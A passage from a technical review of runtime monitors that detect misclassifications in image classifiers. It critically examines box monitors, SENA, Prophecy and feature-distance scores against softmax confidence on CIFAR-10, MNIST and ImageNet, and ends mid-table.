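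A single box around the four correct predictions covers the range 0.078 to 0.79 for one output and 0.062 to 0.71 for the other. It contains the whole box around the two wrong predictions. If the correct predictions form two clusters instead, each pair gets its own small box, and neither overlaps the box for wrong predictions. Four new inputs that the network also assigns to class 1 would get these verdicts:

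| Outputs for the new input | One box for correct predictions | Two boxes for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | Accept | Accept |
| (0.34, 0.33) | Uncertain | Reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | Accept | Reject |
| (0.90, 0.80) | Reject | Reject |

The input at (0.34, 0.33) lies among the known errors. A monitor with one large box and no record of errors would accept it. A monitor with two small boxes would reject it even without that record, because the input lies outside both boxes.

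Subtracting one output from the other also separates the six training inputs. The difference is 0.008 for both wrong predictions and at least 0.016 for the correct ones. With two classes, softmax confidence rises with this difference, so both errors would have the lowest confidence. The numbers are invented, but they show how a box can miss an error close to the boundary between classes.

Because the "uncertain" verdict indicates that the boxes overlap, Wu and colleagues use its frequency to judge the monitor and the network. They say overlap may occur because the boxes are too coarse or because the network fails to separate correct from incorrect predictions. If smaller boxes remove the overlap, Wu and colleagues attribute it to coarseness.

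Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on MNIST, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and 12 clustering settings. At the last layer, most monitors either gave no "uncertain" verdicts or stopped giving them once the clusters were small enough. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, coarse clusters often led to "uncertain" verdicts, which finer clustering could remove. They conclude that their MNIST network separates correct and incorrect predictions well.

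This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. With enough clusters, every box shrinks to a single point, and boxes overlap only if a correct and a wrong prediction have exactly the same activations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of one vector would make the boxes pointless. The frequency of "uncertain" therefore depends on the clustering as well as the network, and even if it is zero, new errors could still resemble correct predictions.

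The boxes for wrong predictions are also built from very little data. The MNIST classifier labels 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves 144 errors, or about 14 per predicted class, compared with about 6,000 correct predictions per class. A box drawn around so few feature vectors probably covers only a small part of the region where new errors will fall.

Wu and colleagues mixed the 10,000 MNIST test images with 10,000 clothing pictures, which the monitors should reject. The classifier makes only 76 errors on the digits, so ordinary errors were less than 1% of the predictions the monitors should have rejected. The monitors rarely rejected a correct prediction but accepted a very large number of wrong ones, though smaller clusters greatly reduced that number. These results mostly concern clothing rather than ordinary errors on digits. Wu and colleagues also point out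 that a monitor cannot improve how well the network separates the classes.

### Later versions

The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues defines both pattern and box monitors using every training image, including the misclassified ones. It notes that such methods mostly leave open how to treat in-distribution errors. There is a good reason to include the misclassified images in one use of boxes. Engineers can try to prove that no feature vector inside the box leads to an unsafe output, and then use the monitor to check that new inputs stay inside it. The proof should cover everything the network normally does, including its mistakes.

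The tutorial also describes an extension that takes wrong predictions into account. It selects neurons whose values are always positive or always negative for a class, before the activation rule sets negative values to zero. It then sets limits on these neurons in a way meant to avoid the influence of wrong predictions in the training set, and raises an alarm when too many neurons exceed their limits. The extension can help only if wrong predictions produce values that correct predictions rarely produce.

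In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replace the box monitor's yes-or-no output with a score. They count how many limits the new image breaks in each box of the predicted class, and use the lowest count as the score. They treat leaving out misclassified training images as optional, and suggest also leaving out those that the classifier labels with low confidence.

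One version of their score averages this count over all classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities. Suppose an image lies inside a box for "cat" but falls outside 20 limits of the nearest box for "dog". The simple score is 0. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, the weighted score is 0.45 × 20 = 9, whereas at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.2. The weighted score can therefore rise for an image near the boundary between classes, which the original boxes do not detect. But if the image lies inside boxes of both classes, the score is 0 whatever the probabilities.

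Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the scores only on foreign images. For an ImageNet classifier and foreign images similar to the known classes, the weighting raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786, compared with 0.760 for softmax confidence. The weighting has not been tested on ordinary errors.

Other researchers have continued to use wrong predictions to build monitors. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) trains a decision tree on the activations of correct and incorrect predictions. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as that certain neurons must all be below certain values. The monitor uses these rules to label a new prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. On MNIST, one rule for errors matched half of the training errors but only 30% of the test errors, though 80% of the test images it matched were errors.

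The results were much weaker for CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. Gopinath and colleagues had it distinguish cars from trucks, which it did with 98.12% accuracy. They then extracted rules from its 97 errors and 400 of its correct predictions, using activations from an intermediate layer. The published percentages fit a test set of 49 errors and 100 correct predictions:

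| Example rule | Errors matched | Correct predictions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for errors | 4 of 49 (8%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Rule for correct predictions | 34 of 49 (69%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

Neither rule distinguished errors from correct predictions on new images, although Gopinath and colleagues regard the rules as promising. On the training images, both rules matched only the predictions they were meant to match. With 263,168 activations available and only 348 training images, training the tree could easily produce thresholds that separated the two groups by chance.

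## The CIFAR-10 study that compared true positives with false negatives

Comparing activations can show whether errors resemble correct predictions or whether a monitor's record is too coarse to tell them apart. In 2023, while building a monitor called SENA, Ferreira and colleagues compared the activations of true positives and false negatives of the same class. They concluded that the two groups can be very similar, which contradicts the atypicality assumption. But their evidence is limited, and a monitor needs a slightly different comparison.

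### How SENA sets its threshold

SENA stands for similarity-based error-checking of neural activations. It has a separate monitor for each class, built from the training images of that class. To build the monitor for "cat", engineers run every training image of a cat through the trained classifier and record its feature vector. They store the vectors for true positives and false negatives separately.

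There are far more true positives than false negatives, so SENA keeps only the most typical true positives. It finds them with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded vector and adds the curves up. The total is high where many vectors lie close together. SENA keeps the vectors with the highest totals, up to a tenth of the class's training images, or 500 of 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Ferreira and colleagues chose a tenth because earlier work had discarded up to 90% of a dataset without a drastic loss of performance. They did not test other sizes. They kept all the false negatives because there were too few to filter.

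SENA then computes two lists of ordinary straight-line distances. One contains the distance between every pair of representatives, and the other the distance from every representative to every false negative. The lists overlap if the smallest distance to a false negative is less than the largest distance between two representatives. SENA collects all the distances from both lists that fall between these two values, and sets

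threshold = mean of the collected distances + their standard deviation

When the classifier labels a new image "cat", the monitor averages the distances from the image's feature vector to all the cat representatives. It raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

Suppose the monitor for "cat" has three representatives, A, B and C, and the classifier labelled two training cats, F and G, "dog". With invented distances:

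| Training cat | Label | To A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | – | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | Cat | 4 | – | 8 | 6 |
| C | Cat | 6 | 8 | – | 7 |
| F | Dog | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| G | Dog | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The smallest distance to a false negative is 5, and the largest between two representatives is 8. Four distances lie between these values: 6 (from A to C), 6 and 7 (from F), and 7 (from G). Their mean is 6.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the threshold is 7. A new image labelled "cat" with an average distance of 8 would set off the alarm, while one with an average of 6 would not.

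G is well above the threshold, but F is below it. F is also closer, on average, to the representatives than C is to the other two. A wrong prediction can therefore look more typical of its class than a correct one, and any threshold on this score that flags F also flags C.

In realistic numbers, the false negatives have little influence on the threshold. The 500 representatives form 124,750 pairs, and five false negatives would add only 2,500 distances, about 2% of the total. They mainly set the lower end of the overlap, which depends on the single closest pair.

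### What the distance curves show

Ferreira and colleagues plotted both lists of distances as curves for the first four CIFAR-10 classes, using a ResNet, a common type of image network. The curves overlap. They report that some false negatives are closer to true positives than other true positives are to each other, as F is in the example. They call these false negatives outliers and suggest that the density filter helps to exclude them. However, they apply the filter only to true positives, so it cannot remove a false negative.

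The paper does not measure the size of the overlap. Some overlap is almost unavoidable, because the largest of 124,750 distances is bound to be extreme and the curves overlap if even one false negative is closer than that to one representative. It matters much more whether 2% or 80% of the false negatives lie at distances that are normal for true positives.

It is also unclear how many false negatives the curves describe. Just five false negatives would give 2,500 distances, enough to draw a smooth curve. Training errors can be even rarer. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2021), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, used a ResNet that labelled every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 94% of the test images. With that classifier, SENA would have no false negatives, so its threshold for each class would be the largest distance between two representatives.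 Training errors may also differ from the errors that a monitor has to catch, because the network made them on images it had already trained on.

Even if the two curves coincided, the two groups of feature vectors could differ. Suppose the true positives are spread evenly around a circle and all the false negatives lie at one point on it. The distances from that point to the true positives have the same distribution as the distances among the true positives, so the curves are identical. But a monitor that flagged a tiny region around the point would catch every error with almost no false alarms.

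Guan and Loew (2021) prove in *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability* that, with unlimited data, two groups have the same distribution if and only if three sets of distances match: those within the first group, those within the second, and those between the groups. Ruling out a difference between the groups therefore requires comparing all three sets, but SENA does not use the distances among false negatives. In the circle example, these distances are all zero, so including them would reveal the difference.

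With limited data, nearly matching curves can be misleading even when all three sets are available. For each class, Guan and Loew measure the largest gap between the cumulative curves for distances within the class and distances to other classes, then average these gaps. The average is near 0 when the curves match and near 1 when they barely overlap. It was only 0.047 for two interleaved spirals, but a classifier that gave each point the label of its nearest neighbour made almost no mistakes. It was 0.09 for the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, although deep networks can label about 94% of the test images correctly from the same pixels.

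The overlap limits a monitor like SENA, which uses only distances, but it is weaker evidence of a limit on other monitors that read the same activations, such as a probe. Even for SENA, the curves are only a rough guide, because they show individual distances and the monitor uses averages. In the worked example, the distances between representatives range from 4 to 8, but their averages range only from 5 to 7. Because averaging narrows the spread, it can separate two groups whose individual distances overlap.

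Raymaekers and Rousseeuw compared correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 test images, where errors are more common. They measured how far each image lay from the other images of its true class, using the Mahalanobis distance on the ten logits. Among airplanes and cats, misclassified images tended to lie further away. This result is partly built into the measurement, because "cat" is always the largest logit for a correctly classified cat and never for a misclassified one, so it supports the atypicality assumption less than it seems to. Some correctly classified images were also far from every class, including an airplane photographed from an unusual angle and cats in pictures dominated by other objects.

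*Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (Schneider, 2023) measured the average distance from each ImageNet test image to its three nearest training images of any class. In three networks, this distance was 0.7% to 9% larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Errors were slightly less typical on average, but these averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

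### Results on foreign, altered and attacked images

Ferreira and colleagues tested SENA in 38 experiments with classifiers for CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each experiment paired one of these collections with images of another kind. In 16 experiments, the added images belonged to classes the classifier had not been trained to recognize. Another 16 used altered test images, such as blurred or rotated ones, and six used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. For every kind of image, SENA was supposed to flag all wrong predictions and no correct ones.

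The other monitors were the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues, softmax confidence, the largest logit, and an "energy" score that combines all the logits. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely alarms match errors at the chosen threshold:

MCC = (C × P − M × F) / √((C + M)(C + F)(P + M)(P + F))

Here C is the number of caught errors, M of missed errors, F of false alarms, and P of correct predictions that raise no alarm. A perfect monitor scores 1, and alarms unrelated to errors score 0. For a monitor that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct predictions, the MCC is 0.45 if 5% of the predictions are wrong, but 0.70 if half are. Readers can therefore compare scores within one experiment, but not directly between experiments with different shares of errors.

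The table gives each monitor's published average rank among the five, where 1 is best. The average MCC, calculated from the published scores, is in brackets.

| Type of image | Experiments | SENA | Box monitor | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | 16 | 1.5 (0.73) | 1.5 (0.73) | 4.0 (0.44) |
| Altered images | 16 | 2.5 (0.44) | 1.6 (0.51) | 3.8 (0.31) |
| Adversarial images | 6 | 1.2 (0.52) | 1.5 (0.46) | 4.3 (0.19) |

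On unknown classes, SENA and the box monitor each had the best score in eight of the 16 experiments, and both were significantly better than the other three monitors. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, both did worst on images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different classes. SENA scored 0.38 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.80 on pictures of rooms and other scenes. One would expect this if distance works best on images that look very different from the training data.

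On altered images, SENA did worse than the box monitor, and both raised many false alarms. An alteration can make the activations unusual while the label stays correct. SENA came last of the five monitors in five of the experiments, which changed the images' contrast, saturation, opacity or rotation. The published ranks look too favourable to SENA. Re-ranking the published scores gives the box monitor a rank of 2.0 and SENA a rank of 3.0, about the same as the largest logit and the energy score.

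The comparison with softmax confidence depends partly on how the thresholds were chosen. Ferreira and colleagues chose every monitor's threshold without test data, since engineers do not know in advance what images a system will receive. For softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy, they used the threshold with the best MCC on the training images. But the classifier makes few errors on those images, so they are a poor basis for choosing a threshold for new ones. Softmax confidence may therefore have ranked errors better than its scores suggest. The paper does not report AUROCs, which would have shown whether it did.

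None of the tables gives separate results for errors on ordinary test images, even though these are the errors for which the paper questions the atypicality assumption. They were probably a small share of all errors in the unknown-class experiments. If the CIFAR-100 experiment used 10,000 images from each collection, a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would make 630 ordinary errors and 10,000 on the unknown classes. A monitor could miss all 630 and still catch 94% of the errors. Ferreira and colleagues note, when discussing adversarial images, that performance depends on how many out-of-distribution images the system receives.

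In *ShiftGuard* (2026), combining softmax confidence with a simple distance to the class averages did not improve error detection over confidence alone. One suggested explanation is that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly places its confident predictions near the class averages, so distance partly repeats the information in confidence. The paper does not test this explanation or claim that the result applies to better distance measures.

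### Why the threshold uses the wrong group of errors

SENA sorts training images by their true class, but at run time it chooses the monitor by the predicted class. In the worked example, F and G are cats that the classifier labelled "dog", and they helped to set the threshold for "cat". If the classifier labels a similar cat "dog" at run time, SENA uses the monitor for "dog" and ignores the threshold that F and G helped to set.

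The errors that the "cat" monitor checks are false positives of "cat", and none of them contributed to its threshold. Ferreira and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch, but it follows from their definitions.

The two-class example shows how much this can matter. Suppose engineers use class A's true positives and false negatives to set a threshold that flags every input more than 1 from A's mean. It flags all the false negatives and only 19% of the true positives, so it separates the two groups well. But the monitor for A runs only on inputs that the classifier labels A. There it flags the same 19% of true positives but fewer than 1% of the false positives, because most B inputs mistaken for A lie close to A's mean.

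The mismatch weakens another of the paper's main conclusions, that it helps to use both true positives and false negatives to set the threshold. The experiments do not test this conclusion separately, because they include no version of SENA built without false negatives. Ferreira and colleagues call the use of both groups unique to SENA. Wu and colleagues had already used training errors in 2021, but they grouped them by predicted class, which matches how a monitor works at run time. SENA could group its existing errors this way too, using F and G to set the threshold for "dog" instead of "cat". This might not change its results much, since errors have so little influence on the threshold.

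The experimental results are still valid because they count caught errors and false alarms regardless of how SENA chose its threshold. A threshold set with the wrong errors can still work well on images from unknown classes if those images lie far from all the representatives.

The mismatch also does not disprove the observation that true positives and false negatives can be similar. Errors may resemble correct predictions of the class they are mistaken for even more closely than those of their true class. If the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean, a cat labelled "dog" is closer to the average dog than to the average cat. If its distance from the average cat is normal for a cat, and dogs are about as spread out as cats, then its distance from the average dog is small enough to be normal for a dog, and the "dog" monitor would not flag it on the basis of distance.

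In the two-class example, the average misclassified input is 1.53 from the mean of its own class but only 0.47 from the mean of the class it is mistaken for. Comparing errors with their own class, as SENA does, therefore makes them look more unusual than comparing them with the predicted class, which is the comparison that matters at run time. Whether the same is true of the CIFAR-10 classifier depends on how its classes are arranged, which the published curves do not show.

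## Why correct and incorrect images overlap in real classifiers

The two-class example assumed that the classes overlap. In a real classifier, they overlap partly because some images are ambiguous or have the wrong label. The network also never learns to detect some differences between images, and training erases others by packing each class into a small region.

### Ambiguous images

A handwritten digit can fall halfway between a 4 and a 9. Suppose 60% of people read it as a 4 and 40% as a 9. The classifier's best answer is "4", which is wrong whenever the writer meant a 9. Nobody can tell from the activations which digit the writer meant, because the image is the same in both cases.

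Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) made thousands of such digits in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* to test which scores respond to ambiguity. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They blended the lists of two MNIST digits and decoded the result into an image somewhere between the two. They then gave each image several labels, drawn at random according to the probabilities that a group of trained digit classifiers assigned to it. An image can therefore have both "4" and "9" as labels, and a classifier that predicts either one is wrong about the other.

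They mixed these images with an equal number of ordinary MNIST digits, trained new networks on the mixture and computed two scores for the test images. The first, softmax entropy, measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

The first score is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities. It is 0.67 if the classifier gives 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "9", but only 0.06 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The second score is feature density. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the training feature vectors of each class and added the curves, weighted by how common each class is. A low total at an image's feature vector means that its activations are unusual.

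| Comparison | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous digits | Separates them | Overlaps |
| Digits and pictures of clothing | AUROC 0.83 | AUROC 0.999 |

Feature density identified the clothing almost perfectly but could not distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones. The network had seen many ambiguous digits in training, so their activations were not unusual. Entropy was high for ambiguous digits, but it could not reliably identify clothing, for which it could be high or low.

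The near-perfect result for clothing required a ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues constrained so that clearly different inputs keep different features. In two simpler networks without this constraint, feature density had AUROCs of only 0.71 and 0.89. The constraint does not address ambiguity, since an ambiguous digit is similar to clear ones.

More training data does not help either. Training the network on larger and larger parts of the collection raised the feature density of the test images, which measures how familiar they are, but left their entropy, which measures how ambiguous they are, about the same.

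Half of the images in this collection are ambiguous by design, which makes the result more likely. If ambiguous digits were rare, few training images would lie near them, so their density would be lower. The experiment also compares ambiguous images with clear ones, rather than wrong predictions with correct ones, although many errors on the ambiguous images are unavoidable.

Photographs are often ambiguous because they show several things. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which researchers commonly use as its test set, and found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of them. One photograph with the official label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The official label usually reflects the search query that found the picture, and often doesn't describe the most prominent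 object. On images with several valid labels, EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, predicts the class of the largest object 59% of the time and that of the second largest 33% of the time.

Li and colleagues, using an earlier set of annotations, found that softmax confidence was also much lower for ImageNet images with several valid labels than for other images. This lower confidence is useful for detecting errors but makes foreign inputs harder to detect.

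### Wrong labels

If a classifier predicts "keyboard" for a photograph labelled "computer mouse", the standard test counts an error even when the photograph does show a keyboard. Because the prediction is actually right, its activations look like those of other correct predictions.

Other images have the wrong official label. Volkov and colleagues judge that about 12% of the ImageNet validation images are mislabeled. One labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

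Their results make it possible to estimate how many of a good classifier's "errors" are really label errors. Leaving out the images with no valid class, 48,114 remain, and the official label is wrong for 4,150 of them. Whenever a classifier gives a valid answer for one of those 4,150, the official labels count it as an error. The published accuracies imply these figures for three classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy with official labels | Errors with official labels | Errors that were right answers |
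|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 6,221 | at least 1,413 (23%) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 4,898 | at least 1,445 (30%) |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 4,171 | at least 1,396 (33%) |

These figures are minimums, because a valid answer can also count as a mistake when the official label is valid too, as with the mouse and the keyboard. The share grows as classifiers improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the wrong labels stay in the test set.

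Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem. With the new labels, EVA-02's accuracy rises by only 0.05 percentage points. At least 1,396 of its errors become correct, but at least 1,372 predictions that were counted as correct because they matched a wrong official label become errors. EVA-02 probably matched those wrong labels because its training images are mislabeled in the same way. According to Volkov and colleagues, the class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, oncillas and actual tigers, so a classifier can learn to call a tiger a tiger cat.

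The new labels are also imperfect. The seven annotators were not experts on animal species, and they saw other models' suggestions while they worked, which may have biased some labels towards the answers classifiers tend to give. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper appeared.

Label errors can make a monitor look much worse than it is. Suppose a monitor separates real errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.95. If a third of the recorded errors are really right answers, and the monitor ranks them like any other right answer, its measured AUROC is

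⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.80

The true effect is probably smaller, because a monitor may well assign above-average suspicion scores to images with wrong labels. These images tend to be difficult, and EVA-02's prediction is valid for only about a third of them.

*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) lists CIFAR among the datasets whose test sets can contain wrong or missing labels. Even a low rate of wrong labels would matter for CIFAR-10, because good classifiers make few errors on it. A classifier with 95% accuracy is marked wrong on 500 of the 10,000 test images. If 50 images had wrong labels and the classifier identified all of them correctly, a tenth of its recorded errors would be correct predictions.

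Wrong labels in the training data affect the activations. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 39% of which were wrong. They looked for training images whose ten nearest neighbours in feature space mostly had a different label. After two passes through the data, 45% of the images met this criterion. After 40 passes, the network reproduced almost all the wrong labels and gave a truck labelled "car" features close to those of cars, so only 9% of the images still met it.

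This undermines the record that a monitor uses to detect unusual activations. The early monitors that left out misclassified training images would still include this truck in the record, because the network's prediction matches its label. If the classifier later misclassifies a similar truck as a car, the monitor could then treat its activations as typical of a car.

The network still contained evidence of the wrong labels, though the features showed hardly any of it. Li, Fan and colleagues recovered this evidence by calculating which weights in the last few blocks would change most if the network trained on the image again. This separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. The method is meant for checking training data, where each image already has a label, and has not been tested as a runtime monitor.

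### Features the network never learned

Two images can be easy for a person to tell apart and still have nearly the same feature vector. Li and colleagues trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors were so similar to those of cats that the Mahalanobis distance did hardly better than guessing at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar. Features such as fur or legs are enough to tell cats from vehicles, and dogs have those too.

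Li and colleagues used larger networks to find out how much of such a failure comes from the features and how much from the distance. They collected feature vectors of ImageNet images and foreign images from four networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two groups apart and measured its AUROC on held-out images. No real monitor could be built this way, because nobody knows in advance which foreign images will turn up. The oracle therefore estimates the best separation that any monitor could achieve with those features.

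The oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on foreign images that resemble ImageNet's own classes, even with the largest network that Li and colleagues tried, which had been pre-trained on images from across the internet. They call the shortfall from 1 irreducible, but that is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss patterns that another method would find. For example, if the foreign images formed a ring around the familiar ones, the oracle would do little better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate the groups perfectly.

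The dogs in the first experiment were out-of-distribution, so that result does not measure how often errors on known classes look typical. If "dog" had been one of the classes, training would have penalised the network for confusing dogs with cats, and the network would have learned features that separate most dogs from cats.

The same mechanism can still cause errors on known classes. Training tends to teach a network only the features that help it label the training images. If a dog's ears and snout are enough to identify it in nearly every training photograph, the network may learn little else about dogs. A dog photographed from behind may then produce the features of a cat. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise adults by their suits and so confidently labels a child in a suit as an adult.

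The ImageNet relabelling contains evidence of this in ordinary test images. Volkov and colleagues marked 284 photographs that have only one valid class and show an object a person can identify only by reading text in the picture. EfficientNetV2, which was trained on labelled images, got 51 of them wrong, compared with the 32 expected from its average error rate on single-class images. SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with written descriptions, got about 96% of them right, compared with its average of 89%. EfficientNetV2 had apparently not learned to use the text. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the errors also had typical activations.

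The right remedy depends on the cause of the overlap. Training cannot settle whether an ambiguous digit is a 4 or a 9, but a network can learn a missing feature from more varied data or a different training task. A monitor added after training can recover that feature only if an earlier layer still contains the information.

### Tightly packed classes

A network may also detect a difference in its early layers and discard it later. When training continues after a network labels all its training images correctly, the feature vectors of each class move closer to their class average, and the class averages become equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse*, the source of the nearest-mean rule in the two-class example, described it in 2020.

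If the features of new images also collapsed completely, every image the classifier labels "cat" would have the same feature vector, whether it showed a cat or a dog. No monitor that reads those features could then do better than guessing. In practice, the features of new images collapse only partially, since softmax confidence, which is calculated from the same features, detects many errors.

Tight packing can make errors easier or harder for a monitor to detect, depending on how many errors stay in the gap between the classes. In the two-class example, moving the means from ±1 to ±3 has the same effect as making each class a third as wide, and it made errors much easier to detect because they fell in the gap. Errors become harder to detect if training also pulls misclassified images into the middle of the wrong class.

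Zhu and colleagues argue that over-tight classes do make errors harder to detect. They measure tightness by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class averages:

feature space uniformity = distance within classes / distance between classes

If two cat images are typically 2 apart and the class averages are 10 apart, the uniformity is 0.2. If training halves the distance between cat images and leaves the averages where they are, the uniformity falls to 0.1.

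Their main test uses outlier exposure, a popular way to prepare a classifier for foreign inputs. During training, the network also sees a large set of unrelated pictures and learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for each of them. This packed the known classes more tightly. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting errors on known classes, first with ordinary training and then with outlier exposure:

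| Classes | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.901 → 0.900 | 0.931 → 0.931 | 0.931 → 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.849 → 0.838 | 0.885 → 0.864 | 0.862 → 0.843 |

On CIFAR-10, two of the three changes in AUROC are smaller than the variation between training runs. But a change that matters in use may not show up in the AUROC. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a threshold that flags 5% of correct predictions missed 30% of the errors after ordinary training and 39% after outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, all three networks clearly got worse.

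*The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) also reports, from a separate experiment with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, that outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.857 to 0.840 and raised the AUROC for foreign images from 0.847 to 0.900. A change that makes foreign images easier to detect can therefore make ordinary errors harder to detect.

Tight packing may be the reason, but this is less certain. Outlier exposure also made the networks less confident in their correct predictions, which by itself brings the confidence of correct and wrong predictions closer together. Zhu and colleagues see both effects as part of the same compression, but the experiment does not separate them. The experiment also measured softmax confidence, so it is only indirect evidence that the feature vectors of correct and wrong predictions overlap more.

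Their method, OpenMix, adds an extra class for unrelated pictures and blends those pictures with training images, so the network also trains on examples between the known classes and the extra one. Errors were easier to detect than with ordinary training, and the classes were less tightly packed. This agrees with their explanation, though OpenMix also changes what the network learns about uncertain images.

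### Whether errors look more like foreign images

All four causes can make a wrong prediction look like a correct one. Cen and colleagues set out to compare wrong predictions with foreign images as well, and at first sight their results support the atypicality assumption. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, showed it images from another collection, and tested how well softmax confidence separated each pair of groups:

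| Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions and wrong predictions | 0.857 |
| Correct predictions and foreign images | 0.847 |
| Wrong predictions and foreign images | 0.506 |

By this score, misclassified images from known classes are indistinguishable from foreign images and quite different from correctly classified ones. The pattern held for most of the scores and networks tested, and for video as well as photographs.

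When they compared the feature vectors directly, they found the reverse. The average similarity was 0.80 between wrong and correct predictions, but only 0.73 between wrong predictions and foreign images. Cen and colleagues explain how both results can be true with an invented example in which each image has two activations, s and t:

| Image | (s, t) | Score −s | Score t/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | (2, 2) | −2 | 1 |
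| Wrong prediction | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Foreign image | (1, 3) | −1 | 3 |

The activations for the wrong prediction are at a distance of 1.4 from those for the correct prediction and 2 from those for the foreign image. The score −s is the same for the wrong prediction and the foreign image, even though those two are farther apart, while t/s is the same for the wrong and correct predictions. Each score measures only one aspect of the activations, so two images can get the same value even if they differ in every other respect.

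Softmax confidence behaves like −s. It is low when no class scores clearly highest, whether the picture could be a cat or a dog or shows something else. Other scores can separate these two cases better. One of them, ODIN, slightly alters the image and rescales the logits before computing the confidence. In a test with different classes, ODIN separated wrong predictions from foreign images with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for softmax confidence.

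Another of their results fits less well with the idea that errors have typical activations. They scored each image by how dissimilar its feature vector was from those of its nearest training images. The score averaged 0.057 for correct predictions, 0.158 for wrong ones and 0.179 for foreign images. Although it uses only features, not class probabilities, it separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.849.

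Average similarity and distance to the nearest neighbours measure different things. An image halfway between the cats and the dogs is fairly similar to many training images but not very close to any of them. It can therefore resemble correct predictions more than foreign images do and still be unusually far from its nearest neighbours.

An AUROC of 0.849 also allows a large overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect predictions. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would catch about 77% of the errors and raise false alarms on about 23% of the correct predictions. The remaining errors would look typical. Ferreira and colleagues' overlapping distance curves for CIFAR-10 show that some errors resemble correct predictions but not how many, so they are compatible with a separation of this size.

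The contrast with the ambiguous digits probably comes from the training images. Mukhoti and colleagues trained on ambiguous digits that filled the space between the classes. Because one image could have several labels, the network could not assign it to a single class, so a new ambiguous digit had many close neighbours. Each CIFAR-100 training image has one label, and a network that learns those labels moves most of the training images out of the space between the classes. A new image that lands there has few close neighbours, so a distance measure can detect it.

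If this explanation is right, tight packing makes errors in the gap between classes easier to detect but hides errors that training has drawn into the wrong class. Wrong labels and missing features add to the hidden errors because they can place an image well inside a class it does not belong to.

Even where distance detected errors, it did not beat softmax confidence. For the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the AUROCs were close, at 0.849 for distance and 0.857 for confidence. When Cen and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on a much larger dataset, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 73% to 86%. The AUROC for confidence also rose, to 0.896, while the AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance was only 0.831.

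## Feature distance against softmax confidence on clean test images

On ordinary test images, distance in feature space detects errors far better than chance, but usually less well than softmax confidence. The gap was small in the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cen and colleagues, but *ShiftGuard*, a November 2026 paper, found a larger one on CIFAR-10. *ShiftGuard* also calculated how many predictions a system could safely accept using each score.

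### How ShiftGuard compared the scores

The classifier is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. It labels 92.92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which leaves 708 errors. *ShiftGuard* does not test the classifier on altered images or images from other datasets, so all 708 errors are on images from the training distribution.

The 50,000 training images serve five separate purposes:

| Images | Purpose |
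|---|---|
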